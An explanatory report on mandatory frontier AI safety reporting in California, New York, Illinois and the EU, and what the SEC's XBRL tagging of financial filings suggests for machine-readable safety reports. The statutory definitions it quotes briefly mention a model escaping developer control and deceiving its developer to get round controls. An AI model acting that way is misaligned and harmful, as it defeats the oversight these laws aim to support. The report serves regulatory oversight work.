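# Machine-readable AI safety reports and what regulators could learn from them

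## What must frontier AI developers report, and in what form?

In AI safety reports, developers of the most capable AI models describe what a model can do, how they tested it, what harm it might cause and what they have done to prevent that harm. Developers first published these reports voluntarily, usually as "system cards" or "model cards". California made some of this reporting mandatory in January 2026, and New York and Illinois follow in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 separately requires companies that supply general-purpose AI models to document them.

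Nearly all of this material is prose that people have to read. Public companies in the United States, by contrast, label each figure in their accounts using XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language), an open standard that software can read. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises these companies, uses software to compare the filings and look for unusual ones. Software could process a safety report in that style without human help or loss of meaning, which would make the report machine-readable.

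Machine-readable reports could help an official at a state agency find contradictions in what developers tell her. Suppose she holds long reports from five developers. One company writes that outside testers found no serious weakness in a model's safeguards, but three months later it sends her a confidential summary that mentions a weakness "known from external testing". Another company gives two release dates for the same model, eighty pages apart. She could easily spot either conflict if the two statements were side by side, but at present she has to find them by reading through the documents.

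### One figure in three formats

The American state laws apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, where an operation is a single calculation by a chip. A developer's model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, for example, would exceed that threshold.

In a PDF, the figure appears in a sentence on page 61: "We estimate total training compute at about 3 × 10²⁶ operations." A person understands this at once. A program can find the number, but it has to infer from the surrounding text that the number measures compute and refers to this model rather than its predecessor. A language model will often guess this correctly, but not always.

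A fixed web form has a box headed "Training compute". The developer types in the number, and the agency's database puts it in the same column as every other developer's number, which makes them easy to compare. But the database doesn't include the caveat on page 61 of the developer's document.

A tagged document looks just like the PDF to a human reader, but the number has a hidden label that software can read. The label gives the name of the item (training compute), the model, the unit and the date. Tagging doesn't move the sentence or its caveat.

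That label is a *tag*, which marks a figure or passage as one defined item. A *taxonomy* is the official list of items that filers can tag, with their definitions and the relations between them. It would settle whether "training compute" includes fine-tuning, the further training that a developer gives a finished model. A *schema* specifies which fields a record has and what each may contain, so that training compute must be a single number and the release date must be a date. A *validation rule* is an automatic test that either rejects a filing that fails or produces a warning. One rule might reject a negative amount of compute, and another might warn the agency that a company has filed as a frontier developer but reported less than 10²⁶ operations. Where the taxonomy has no suitable item, a filer may make up a *custom tag*, which software can read but cannot match with other filers' tags.

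*Structured disclosure* is the wider term for any report whose contents are in defined fields, so that the same item always appears in the same place. It includes both web forms and tagged documents.

### What California, New York and Illinois require

The three state laws share most of their wording. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, came first. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) both take effect on 1 January 2027, although some duties in SB 315 begin a year later.

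All three laws apply to a "frontier developer", a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, has heavier duties. The reports cover catastrophic risk, which the statutes define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

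A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework on its website, explaining how it assesses and manages these risks, and must comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a capability counts as dangerous, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. In Illinois, this duty starts on 1 January 2028.

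With each new or substantially modified model comes a transparency report, due by the day of deployment. Every frontier developer must give seven items:

- its website
- a means of contacting it
- the release date
- the languages the model supports
- the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions on use

A large developer also summarizes its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework.

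Several of the seven items would fit into a form, but none of the three states provides one. A developer may instead put all of the information into a larger document such as a system card, so the release date can appear anywhere in a long PDF. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee observed in its analysis of SB 53 that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". In the law's opening findings, the California Legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the law does very little to standardise the reports it requires.

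Two further documents go to the state in confidence. One is a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of a large developer's models, which the developer normally sends every three months. It goes to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) in California, a new office within the Department of Financial Services in New York, and the Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security in Illinois. In California, a developer may set another reasonable schedule by writing to Cal OES; in New York, the office must agree to the change. Two companies' summaries therefore need not cover the same months, which makes them harder to compare.

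The other confidential document is the incident report. All three states define four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to model weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

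Developers do not have to report a theft of model weights that hurts nobody. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they have enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers in all three states must notify the appropriate authority, which may be the police, within 24 hours.

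The statutes come closest to prescribing a form for incident reports. The agency's reporting mechanism must collect the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. These amount to one date, one yes-or-no answer and two passages of prose. California's mechanism is already open. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a secure portal where developers submit incident reports and internal-use summaries, and where members of the public can also report incidents.

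New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a disclosure statement, a kind of registration that lists the developer's names, addresses, principal owners and contact persons. Developers renew it every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. Each state's agency prescribes the form of this statement, but developers choose how to write their risk assessments.

### What stays hidden, and what a false statement costs

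Frameworks and transparency reports are public, but incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the states' public-records laws. CalMatters (2025) noted that California's transparency measures "stop short of full public visibility" for this reason. The public will see only anonymised, aggregated information about incidents in annual reports, which begin in California in 2027, in New York in 2028 and in Illinois in 2029. Researchers outside government cannot check what a company publishes against what it files, because only the agency has both.

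Developers may redact what they publish only to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and must keep the full text for five years. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not require developers to routinely give the agency the full text. Illinois instead requires large developers, from 2028, to hire an independent third-party auditor every year to check their compliance. The auditor may see the unredacted versions, if necessary on the developer's premises and without taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary of the findings.

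The California, New York and Illinois laws all forbid frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about their compliance with their own frameworks. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation in California, and $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one in New York and Illinois. For a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties.

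The penalty clauses apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model is under the same ban on false statements about risk but faces no fine under these clauses for breaking it. New York and Illinois separately charge $1,000 for each day that false information in the disclosure statement goes uncorrected.

### The European form and the European report

In the EU, companies may sign a voluntary code of practice, drawn up by independent experts, to show that they meet the AI Act's obligations. Companies that do not sign must show this in some other way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

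The chapter on transparency includes the most structured document in the field, the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. It is a Word file with tick boxes, number fields and recommended word counts. It recommends 20 words for the model's architecture, 200 for its intended uses and 400 for the design of the training process. It also has separate fields for the provider, the model, the document's version number and the date of its last update. The version number and date would help anyone trace changes.

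The same fact can appear in it at different levels of detail for different readers. The AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, gets the number of parameters (another word for weights) to at least two significant figures. National authorities and "downstream providers", the companies that build the model into their own products, get a range, such as 100 to 500 billion. For training compute, the AI Office gets two significant figures, national authorities get an order of magnitude, and downstream providers get nothing. A coarse figure can be a sensible alternative to a redaction, because readers can still use it to make comparisons.

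However, the form has a free-text box next to the compute field for the method of measurement. The EU has not yet prescribed a method by delegated act, so two providers can enter numbers that look comparable but were obtained in different ways. The form covers size, data, computation, energy and distribution, but it has no field for the results of dangerous-capability tests.

Under the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, signatories keep the Model Documentation Form up to date, give the relevant parts to downstream providers, and give the AI Office information from it only on request. A request must state its legal basis and purpose, and may cover only items strictly necessary at the time. The AI Act's confidentiality rules protect whatever the provider hands over.

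Only providers of the most advanced models have to report on safety testing, which they do in a separate document, the Safety and Security Model Report. *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the law firm BCLP, explains that they must give this report to the AI Office before placing the model on the market. It must detail how they identified and analysed systemic risks, the AI Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. The Commission offers a fillable form for the transparency chapter but only a PDF of the safety chapter, so developers enter facts about a model's size in a form and write the case for its safety as prose. The safety chapter, in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), also contains a general principle that information-sharing should go with "proportionate protection of sensitive information".

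Fines for false information can be far higher in Europe than in the American states. Article 101 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows the Commission to fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Grounds for a fine include giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request for information.

### The Hiroshima questionnaire

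Companies can also report under the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries began in 2023 and which led to a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the accompanying reporting framework, a questionnaire of 39 questions in seven sections, and publishes the answers. Every participant answers the same questions in the same order, so a reader can easily find and compare different companies' accounts of their risk evaluations. Software could also match the answers by question, but each answer is prose, so extracting information from it raises the same problem as with PDFs. There is no fine for empty or evasive answers.

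| Duty | Who owes it | Recipient and deadline | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework (California, New York; Illinois from 2028) | Large frontier developers | Public, on own website; yearly review | Free prose on ten topics |
| Transparency report (all three states) | Frontier developers; large ones add risk summaries | Public, on own website, by deployment | Free prose; in Illinois the risk summaries must be "machine-readable" |
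| Internal-use risk summary (all three states) | Large frontier developers | State agency, in confidence, normally every three months | Free prose |
| Incident report (all three states) | Frontier developers | State agency, in confidence; 15 days in California, 72 hours elsewhere | Short form with mostly prose answers |
| Disclosure statement (New York, Illinois) | Large frontier developers | State agency; every two years or every year | Form set by the agency |
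| Audit report (Illinois from 2028) | Large frontier developers, through an auditor | Redacted copy public within 30 days | Prose with compulsory contents |
| EU Model Documentation Form | Signatories of the transparency chapter | Downstream providers; AI Office on request | Fixed form in Word |
| EU Safety and Security Model Report | Signatories with the most advanced models | AI Office, before the model reaches the market | Prose |
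| Hiroshima reporting framework | Volunteers | OECD, which publishes the answers | Fixed questions, prose answers |

### "Machine-readable" in Illinois

The Illinois Act differs from the other entries in the table. The Illinois General Assembly copied California's list of risk summaries and added that large developers must provide them "in a machine-readable format to facilitate verification of model claims". But the Act does not define "machine-readable", name a schema, or tell the agency to write one.

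A developer could comply in very different ways. It might publish a PDF with selectable text and argue that this is enough because a computer can open it. It might publish a data file with four fields, one for each summary, and paste several pages of prose into each. Software could read that file but extract almost nothing from it to compare with another company's file. Or the developer might break its results down into separate tests, scores and dates under field names it chose itself, which amounts to a report made up entirely of custom tags. Only this last approach would help much with verification, and even then someone would have to match one company's fields to another's.

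The rule allowing developers to report through a system card does not seem to exempt them from the format requirement. The rule covers the paragraphs of the Act that list the report's contents, and the format requirement is in a separate paragraph. It is less clear when the format requirement begins to apply. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets no later date for transparency reports, but the summaries concern assessments under a framework that Illinois does not require until 2028. Most large developers will already have a framework because California requires one, so the cautious reading is that the format requirement applies to them from 1 January 2027.

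Lawyers have paid little attention to machine-readability so far. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives it half a line in a comparison table, and its advice to clients is mostly about auditors and internal controls. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) likewise singles out the annual audit as the main difference between Illinois and the other two states. The meaning of "machine-readable" could be tested if the attorney general sues a developer for failing to publish "a compliant document", which carries the same maximum penalty as a false statement.

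New York could establish a common format more directly. The RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, lets the new office adopt rules to implement the law and consider additional reporting requirements, including requiring developers to send it their frameworks. That power seems broad enough to cover a standard template, though the Act does not mention one.

Federal action could supersede these state requirements. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that sought to "wrest control of AI regulation away from the states" (PYMNTS, *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks*, 2026). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act little more than a week later. In June 2026 a second order set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models, which Latham & Watkins regard as a sign of growing federal interest. The state laws allow for a federal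 system. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and California and New York may each designate a federal incident-reporting regime that developers can follow instead of the state's own. Illinois would accept a federal substitute for its whole Act, but only one that includes independent audits. New York would still receive the contents of any common federal incident form, because developers who take the federal route there must send the state office a copy of every report.

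## How does XBRL turn a financial report into data?

Illinois requires machine-readable risk summaries but doesn't define "machine-readable". The federal Financial Data Transparency Act of 2022, quoted in the SEC's *Semi-Annual Report to Congress Regarding Public and Internal Use of Machine-Readable Data* (2026), defines it as data that a computer can easily process without human intervention and without any loss of meaning. XBRL preserves the meaning of a number by recording what it measures, for which company, over what period and in what unit.

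### From the printed page to the database

Suppose an invented company, Northfield Instruments, publishes an income statement headed "in millions of dollars". The row for revenue shows 4,218.6 in the column for 2025. The employee preparing the filing selects that number in her software and tags it. EDGAR, the SEC's electronic filing system, then receives the following information along with the printed page:

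| Part of the tag | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Item | RevenueFromContractWithCustomerExcludingAssessedTax | Sales to customers, without the taxes collected on them |
| Company | Northfield's Central Index Key | The number by which the SEC identifies each filer |
| Period | 2025-01-01 to 2025-12-31 | The full year |
| Unit | USD | US dollars |
| Scale | 6 | Multiply the printed number by 10⁶ |
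| Precision | −5 | Accurate to the nearest 10⁵ dollars, or $100,000 |

The database stores the value as 4,218,600,000, while a reader still sees 4,218.6 on the page. Another company may print its revenue in thousands, but the database also stores that figure in single dollars, so software can compare the two directly.

Correct figures may not add up after rounding. If two products each bring in $1.4 million, their total is $2.8 million, so a table rounded to whole millions shows 1 and 1 with a total of 3. Software that adds up the figures can allow for the difference if the data includes how far each one was rounded.

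Some figures need one more label, which XBRL calls a *dimension*. For example, Northfield may also report its revenue from Europe, using the same item name and year as its total revenue. Without a dimension for the region, the database would contain two conflicting figures for the company's revenue.

### Definitions, sums and custom tags

The item names come from a taxonomy that the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which sets American accounting standards, updates every year. The taxonomy defines each item and specifies whether its value is an amount of money, a percentage, a date or text. It also specifies whether the item applies to a period, as revenue does, or to a single day, as cash in the bank does. Amounts of money usually also have a balance type, which is debit for assets and expenses and credit for liabilities and income.

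The taxonomy also records how totals are calculated, giving each component a weight of +1 or −1. For gross profit, revenue has a weight of +1 and the cost of what was sold has a weight of −1. If Northfield's costs are $2,530.1 million, software calculates 4,218.6 − 2,530.1 = 1,688.5 and compares the result with the gross profit in the filing. Because the weight already subtracts the costs, Northfield has to file them as a positive number. If it filed them as −2,530.1, the software would add them to revenue and get 6,748.7.

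Companies do not all have the same lines in their accounts, so each one submits its own list of sums with its report. This gives the company some control over what is checked, because software that relies on the list cannot check a sum the company has left out.

Suppose Northfield takes refundable deposits from customers who lease its instruments, and the taxonomy has no item for them. Northfield could create a custom tag called "RefundableInstrumentDeposits", describe it as a credit amount in dollars, and include it in the sum for current liabilities. Software could read the amount and check the total, but it could not match the tag to another company's "CustomerEquipmentDeposits", even though the two mean the same thing. Some custom tags are necessary because businesses differ, but preparers create others only because they missed the standard item. SEC staff can use a program called iView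 to pick out the custom tags in a filing, and in 2023 the SEC published a sample letter showing the comments that companies might receive about their XBRL.

Tags can also mark blocks of text. For example, companies must tag their insider trading policies and their descriptions of how they manage cybersecurity risk. Software can collect the cybersecurity passages from thousands of annual reports and show which words have changed since the previous year. The tag identifies the subject of a passage, but someone still has to work out what the company is claiming and whether it is true. Frontier AI frameworks, which cover ten set topics in prose, could carry similar tags.

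### One document instead of two

The SEC began with a simpler format, XML, which is a general language for structured data. In 2005 it adopted rules that required certain disclosures in XML, mostly for forms with a standard layout. Filers can usually type their answers into a web form, and the SEC's software converts them to XML. Financial statements do not fit into a fixed form so easily, and in 2009 the SEC required companies to file them in XBRL.

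For the next decade, companies prepared each report twice, first as an ordinary web document for people to read and then as a tagged copy of the data, filed as a separate exhibit. If someone corrected a figure in the document at the last minute and forgot to update the copy, investors reading the report and investors using the database got different numbers.

Inline XBRL puts the tags inside the document that people read, which removes the need for a second copy. The SEC adopted it in 2018 and required it from June 2019 for the largest companies using American accounting standards, from June 2020 for the next tier and from June 2021 for all others.

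Most of the main corporate filings now have to include some machine-readable data. According to the SEC staff report of June 2026, 43 of the 55 forms, schedules and statements under three central provisions of securities law require it. The required portion can be very small. On Form S-8, which companies use to register shares for their employees, they have to tag only the exhibit showing the filing fee.

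### Automatic checks on a small balance sheet

Once the figures have tags, software can test them against each other. Here is the balance sheet of another invented company, Harrow Tools, in thousands of dollars:

| Assets | | Liabilities and equity | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 12,000 | Accounts payable | 9,000 |
| Receivables | 8,000 | Accrued liabilities | 400 |
| Inventory | 10,000 | Long-term debt | 30,600 |
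| Total current assets | 30,000 | Total liabilities | 40,000 |
| Property and equipment | 50,000 | Equity | 40,000 |
| Total assets | 80,000 | Total liabilities and equity | 80,000 |

Suppose Harrow tags its equity as 38,000. Assets must equal liabilities plus equity, but Harrow's liabilities of 40,000 plus equity of 38,000 come to 78,000, which is less than its assets. Software can find this error without knowing anything about Harrow's business, although the equation alone does not show which of the three figures is wrong.

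If Harrow instead tags its total current assets as 31,000, the subtotal no longer matches cash, receivables and inventory, which add up to 30,000. The test for total assets also fails, because 31,000 + 50,000 is 81,000. The filer gets two messages about one mistake. Both involve the subtotal, so that is the first figure to check.

Errors of scale are easy to find if they affect a single line. Harrow might forget the scale on its property and equipment, so that the database records $50,000 instead of $50 million. The components of total assets then add up to $49.95 million less than the reported total. The gap is exactly 999 times the recorded figure, which strongly suggests that someone left out a factor of 1,000.

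But if Harrow forgets the scale on every line, the database contains total assets of $80,000, liabilities of $40,000 and equity of $40,000, and every sum is correct. Software has to compare the filing with something outside it, such as last year's filing, to detect that the company seems to have lost 99.9% of its assets. SEC staff can also use iView to sort the figures in a filing by scale.

Finally, Harrow might tag its accrued liabilities as −400. XBRL US, a non-profit consortium that supports the standard, has a validation rule, DQC_0015, that flags this error. XBRL US's *Negative Values* (2015) documents the rule and gives a similar example, accrued liabilities of −400,000 dollars, which "should not have a negative value". The warning lists the item, amount, date and unit so that the filer can find the figure. Filers often make this mistake by copying how the page looks. Accountants print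 many deductions in parentheses, and a preparer may read these as minus signs, although the tagged value should normally stay positive.

The rule needs constant maintenance. According to XBRL US, it covers thousands of items, some of which can be negative in particular circumstances, such as when a company is showing an adjustment. The consortium has also had to remove items from the list because the rule produced false positives. "Other income" can be negative at an insurer that includes investment losses in it. Severance costs are estimates, so a company that overestimated them one year may reverse part of the cost the next. In June 2018 XBRL US also removed revenue from contracts with customers, the item in the Northfield example, so the rule would no longer flag Northfield's revenue if the company tagged it as minus $4.2 billion.

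A sign rule can't catch a wrong sign in an item that can be either positive or negative. XBRL International's *Positive and negative values* explains that profit and loss share a single item, in which a positive value means a profit. A $3 million loss entered with the wrong sign is therefore read as a valid $3 million profit, and the error goes unnoticed unless another check, such as a sum, exposes it.

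DQC_0015 is one of 138 rules that XBRL US has written for American accounts. Companies can run them for free before filing. XBRL US also works with the SEC to build them into EDGAR, and the FASB has included rules in its taxonomy since 2020. When a company submits a test filing, EDGAR returns some warnings, which the company then has to check for false positives, according to XBRL International's *XBRL US DQC offers guidance on warnings in SEC test filings*.

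XBRL International's *Making a difference* describes validation rules as very good at finding inconsistencies, mismatches and implausible values, but unable to detect every error. They are weakest against a lie that is recorded properly. Suppose Harrow invents $5 million of sales to customers who have not yet paid. Double-entry bookkeeping records every transaction on two sides, so a fictitious sale balances as well as a real one. Leaving tax aside, Harrow's receivables and equity each rise by $5 million, which brings both total assets and liabilities plus equity to $85 million. All the subtotals add up, nothing is negative and the scale is right. The SEC needs statistical screening to look for such cases. An AI developer's false safety claim could pass the same kinds of test if the developer repeated it consistently.

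### The filing fee, which EDGAR can check by itself

EDGAR can do much more with one small part of a filing, the tagged exhibit that shows how a company calculated its registration fee. A company that registers new securities for sale usually pays the SEC a fee in proportion to their value. Suppose it registers 2 million shares at up to $25 each, and the rate is $150 per million dollars (invented for simplicity). The shares are worth up to $50 million, so the fee is $7,500.

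EDGAR can repeat every step. The SEC's *EDGAR XBRL Guide (Filing Fee Extract)* (2024) sets out the tests almost as formulas:

- The number of securities times the price of each equals the value of the offering.
- That value times the fee rate equals the fee.
- The fees on the separate lines add up to the total.
- The rate is the one in force on the day of submission.
- An amount carried over from an earlier filing matches the amount in that filing.

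The last two tests compare the exhibit with facts that the company does not control. The SEC publishes the fee rate and already has the earlier filing. But it has no official figure to compare with a company's reported revenue. An agency that receives an AI developer's test results has the same problem, because it cannot use a formula to calculate what the score should have been.

The fee check still depends on data in older filings. If the earlier registration has its fee information in the filing's header, SEC staff will verify the amount manually, according to an EDGAR message reproduced in *SEC fee data issues will now trigger filing suspensions* by Toppan Merrill, a firm that prepares SEC filings. The SEC therefore claims only that EDGAR can check the calculation automatically "in many cases".

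Staff used to do all of this work by hand, and in 2020 they reviewed about 610 filings with errors in their fee data, according to Toppan Merrill. The SEC adopted the tagging requirement in 2021 and applied it to the largest companies from July 2024 and to all others from July 2025. The SEC also built a fillable form that creates the tagged exhibit, so companies can comply without knowing XBRL.

Penalties for mistakes came later still. Under the SEC guide, failing a test that a filing "must" pass suspends the filing, while failing one that it "should" pass only produces a warning. At first many faults in the fee data led only to warnings. In February 2026 the SEC announced that EDGAR would suspend filings with incorrect or incomplete fee data from 16 March, as Wilson Sonsini's *Remember to Double-Check Filing Fee Exhibits* (2026) reported. EDGAR still only issues warnings in some instances,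 according to Cooley's *March 2026 One-Minute Reads* (2026). Although the fee calculation is mainly multiplication and addition, the SEC took almost four and a half years to go from adopting the rule to generally rejecting bad data.

### Common identifiers and the joint standards of 2026

All these checks take place within one agency, which gives every filer its own number. Comparing records across agencies is harder because one regulator may list "Northfield Instruments, Inc." and another "Northfield Instr.", and a subsidiary may have nearly the same name. A common identifier is a code that identifies the same company, currency or country in every database.

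The Financial Data Transparency Act required nine federal agencies, including the SEC, the Federal Reserve and the Treasury, to agree on such codes. They missed the December 2024 deadline, as FedScoop's *Financial regulatory agencies have fallen behind on joint data standards* reported, and finished in June 2026. The Federal Register's *Financial Data Transparency Act Joint Data Standards* (2026) adopts the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) for companies, a 20-character code already used around the world. Anyone can look up and reuse the codes for free, but a US company pays roughly $50 to $100 to register one and about the same each year to renew it. The rule also sets standard codes for dates, currencies, countries, US states and types of financial product.

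The agencies had also proposed a common code for individual securities, the Financial Instrument Global Identifier, but dropped it after commenters disagreed about its cost, its usefulness and its origins at the data company Bloomberg. The remaining code for most financial instruments identifies only the type of product. Preferred shares from all companies have the same code, for example, so it can show that a security is a preferred share but not which one.

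The LEI has a similar gap. Some commenters from the municipal bond market objected that it identifies a legal entity, while investors may be relying on something narrower. For example, a city might repay a bond only from its water charges, and the water system may not be a separate legal entity. AI regulators would face the same problem, because an LEI could identify the developer, but safety reports are about particular models and versions, which would need their own codes.

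The agencies set principles for file formats and left the choice of technology open. A format should, as far as practicable, be searchable and machine-readable, define the meaning of the data through schemas and taxonomies, label the same item consistently, and be free of proprietary restrictions. XML and XBRL, which banks already use for their regular reports to regulators, meet these conditions, according to Mayer Brown's *US Regulators Finalize Data Standards to Implement the Financial Data Transparency Act* (2026). The agencies can adopt newer open formats without rewriting the rule.

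The rule took effect on 1 October 2026, but it does not by itself change what any company has to report, because each agency must first apply the standards to its own forms. Seven of the nine must do so through rules that take effect within two years, by about June 2028. The Treasury and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission may choose whether to act. The agencies can adapt the standards or keep their own identifiers, and the Act does not require them to collect any new information. Final disclosure standards for municipal bonds are "still years away", according to *SEC's Sanchez signals flexibility, phase-in options for FDTA rules* (Devitt, 2026).

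## What has XBRL delivered, and at what cost?

The SEC has required tagged accounts since 2009, and researchers have looked for effects on share prices, trading and what companies disclose. Most found modest improvements. But trading shares in the first companies to tag their accounts became more expensive for a time, and many early filings contained errors. There is also much less evidence about the benefits to regulators than to investors.

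### How researchers measured the effects

The SEC introduced XBRL in three steps based on a company's public float, the market value of the shares held by outside investors.

| Public float | Tagging required for periods ending on or after |
|---|---|
| At least $5 billion | 15 June 2009 |
| At least $700 million | 15 June 2010 |
| All other companies | 15 June 2011 |

Until 2011, researchers could therefore compare companies that tagged their accounts with companies that did not yet have to. They usually compare changes, a method called *difference-in-differences*. Suppose share prices of tagged companies took ten days to absorb an annual report before XBRL and seven days afterwards, while the delay at untagged companies fell from twelve days to eleven. The delay fell by three days in the first group and by one in the second, so the estimated effect of XBRL is a two-day reduction. The subtraction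 removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a general recovery from the 2008 financial crisis.

The recovery may not have affected tagged and untagged companies equally, though. If large companies recovered faster than small ones, the estimate of XBRL's effect would include the difference. To reduce this problem, Hirshleifer and Ma (2024), in *The Effect of New Information Technologies on Asset Pricing Anomalies*, paired tagged companies with untagged ones of similar market value. They also avoided using companies that already tag as a comparison for those that start later, which can bias the results of simpler versions of the method.

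Pairing tagged companies with untagged ones has limits. The largest companies have no good match, because hardly any others their size remained untagged after the first step. The third group, which includes the small companies at the centre of the dispute about costs, has no comparison at all, because everyone else was already tagging by 2011. The comparison also ends after a year or two, so it cannot show XBRL's long-run effects.

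Some companies had tagged their accounts voluntarily since 2005. They may have differed from other companies in ways that also affected their share prices, so researchers rely mainly on evidence from the later mandate.

### Share prices reflected the accounts better

If a company's share price mostly follows the market, it reflects little information about the company itself. Dong, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Does Information-Processing Cost Affect Firm-Specific Information Acquisition?*, found that share prices followed the market less closely after companies adopted XBRL. The change was greater at complex companies and those with opaque accounts, where one would expect tags to save investors the most work. Prices also adjusted faster to new information. Using data from 2005 to 2012, the study compared companies that adopted XBRL voluntarily with companies that were required to, and found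 the effect mainly among those required to.

Hirshleifer and Ma studied a different sign of neglected information, which finance researchers call an anomaly. An anomaly is a pattern that lets investors predict returns from public facts. For example, companies whose assets have grown quickly tend to earn lower returns afterwards. If investors read accounts carefully, such patterns should fade, because prices would already reflect the information in them.

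Hirshleifer and Ma compared 252 companies that had begun tagging with 252 that had not, using monthly returns from July 2009 to June 2012. They combined five accounting patterns into one score. Before tagging, each extra point on the score was associated with a return about 0.25% higher the following month. They estimate that XBRL reduced this difference by 0.45 percentage points. They also tested three patterns based on share prices and share issues, which investors could easily follow without XBRL, and found no significant change. This makes it less likely that an unrelated event caused the result.

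The paper is better evidence that XBRL helped than of how much it helped, because the size of the estimate is hard to believe. A reduction of 0.45 points is larger than the original 0.25 points, so taken literally, the estimate implies that the pattern reversed. Hirshleifer and Ma warn that average returns over such a short period are noisy. When they tested the five patterns separately, only two weakened by a statistically significant amount. The paper has also not been peer reviewed.

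They also measured the effect of the SEC first putting company filings online in the 1990s and found it was similar, at 0.39 points. Making public documents easier to process may therefore matter about as much as making them available. California's frontier AI developers already publish their frameworks and transparency reports, so the remaining step is to make these documents easier to process.

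Returns also became less volatile around filings. *The Effect of First Wave Mandatory XBRL Reporting* found this across 1,536 annual and quarterly reports from 428 companies, including in a comparison of 326 tagged companies with 326 untagged ones.

### Small funds caught up, but small investors may not have

The SEC hoped that XBRL would help small investors most, because unlike large banks, they could not pay people to copy figures into a database.

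The earliest evidence suggested the opposite. Researchers compared trading in the first companies to tag with trading in similar companies that had not yet started, in the days around their annual reports. In the year after the mandate, the bid-ask spread, the gap between the prices at which traders offer to buy and sell a share, widened at the tagged companies. Traders widen it when they fear that the other side knows more than they do. Trading volume also fell, particularly in small trades, and the shares became harder to trade without moving the price. A likely explanation is that only investors with good software and skilled staff could use the tags at once. These effects seemed to shrink somewhat in later years. The SEC cites this research as contrary evidence, but only in a footnote.

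Few people were using the tags in 2012. Columbia University surveyed 26 analysts and investors that year, and only 8% of them, about two people, used XBRL data in their models or analysis.

Professional investors with fewer resources seem to have done better. In *Leveling the playing field between large and small institutions*, Bhattacharya, Cho and Kim (2018) compared how large and small institutions reacted to annual reports between 2007 and 2010, using a database of 47 million trade orders from 982 institutions. They counted the top quarter by annual trading volume as large and the rest as small. After companies began tagging, small institutions increased their trading around the reports more than large ones did. They also traded sooner, responded to reports from more companies and chose better shares.

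Bhattacharya and colleagues then repeated their trading tests on the days when companies announced their earnings. These announcements usually come before the annual report, so the report's tags should not affect trading on those days. The researchers found no significant difference between large and small institutions. They also did not find the pattern among institutions that rarely trade, which have little reason to react quickly to a report.

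Their result depends heavily on 2010, when 286 of the 843 companies in their sample filed tagged annual reports, compared with only 13 of 949 in 2009. They got the same result when they extended the analysis to 2012, but by then the database no longer identified institutions, so they had to use the size of an institution's broker as a rough proxy for its own size.

Both findings can be true, because a small fund may employ someone who can write a program to read tagged data, while a person saving for retirement probably can't write one. *Information Processing Costs and Breadth of Ownership* (Kim, Li and Liu, 2019) gives a more hopeful picture of individuals. It found that individuals and foreign institutions held more shares in companies after XBRL was introduced, while American institutions held fewer. But this doesn't show that the individuals read the tagged accounts. Research summarised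 by the American Accounting Association found that bid-ask spreads narrowed and more individual investors opened annual reports after the switch to Inline XBRL. By then investors had had about ten years to build and buy tools.

### Companies disclosed more

The effects described so far come from people reading the same accounts more efficiently. XBRL also seems to have changed the accounts.

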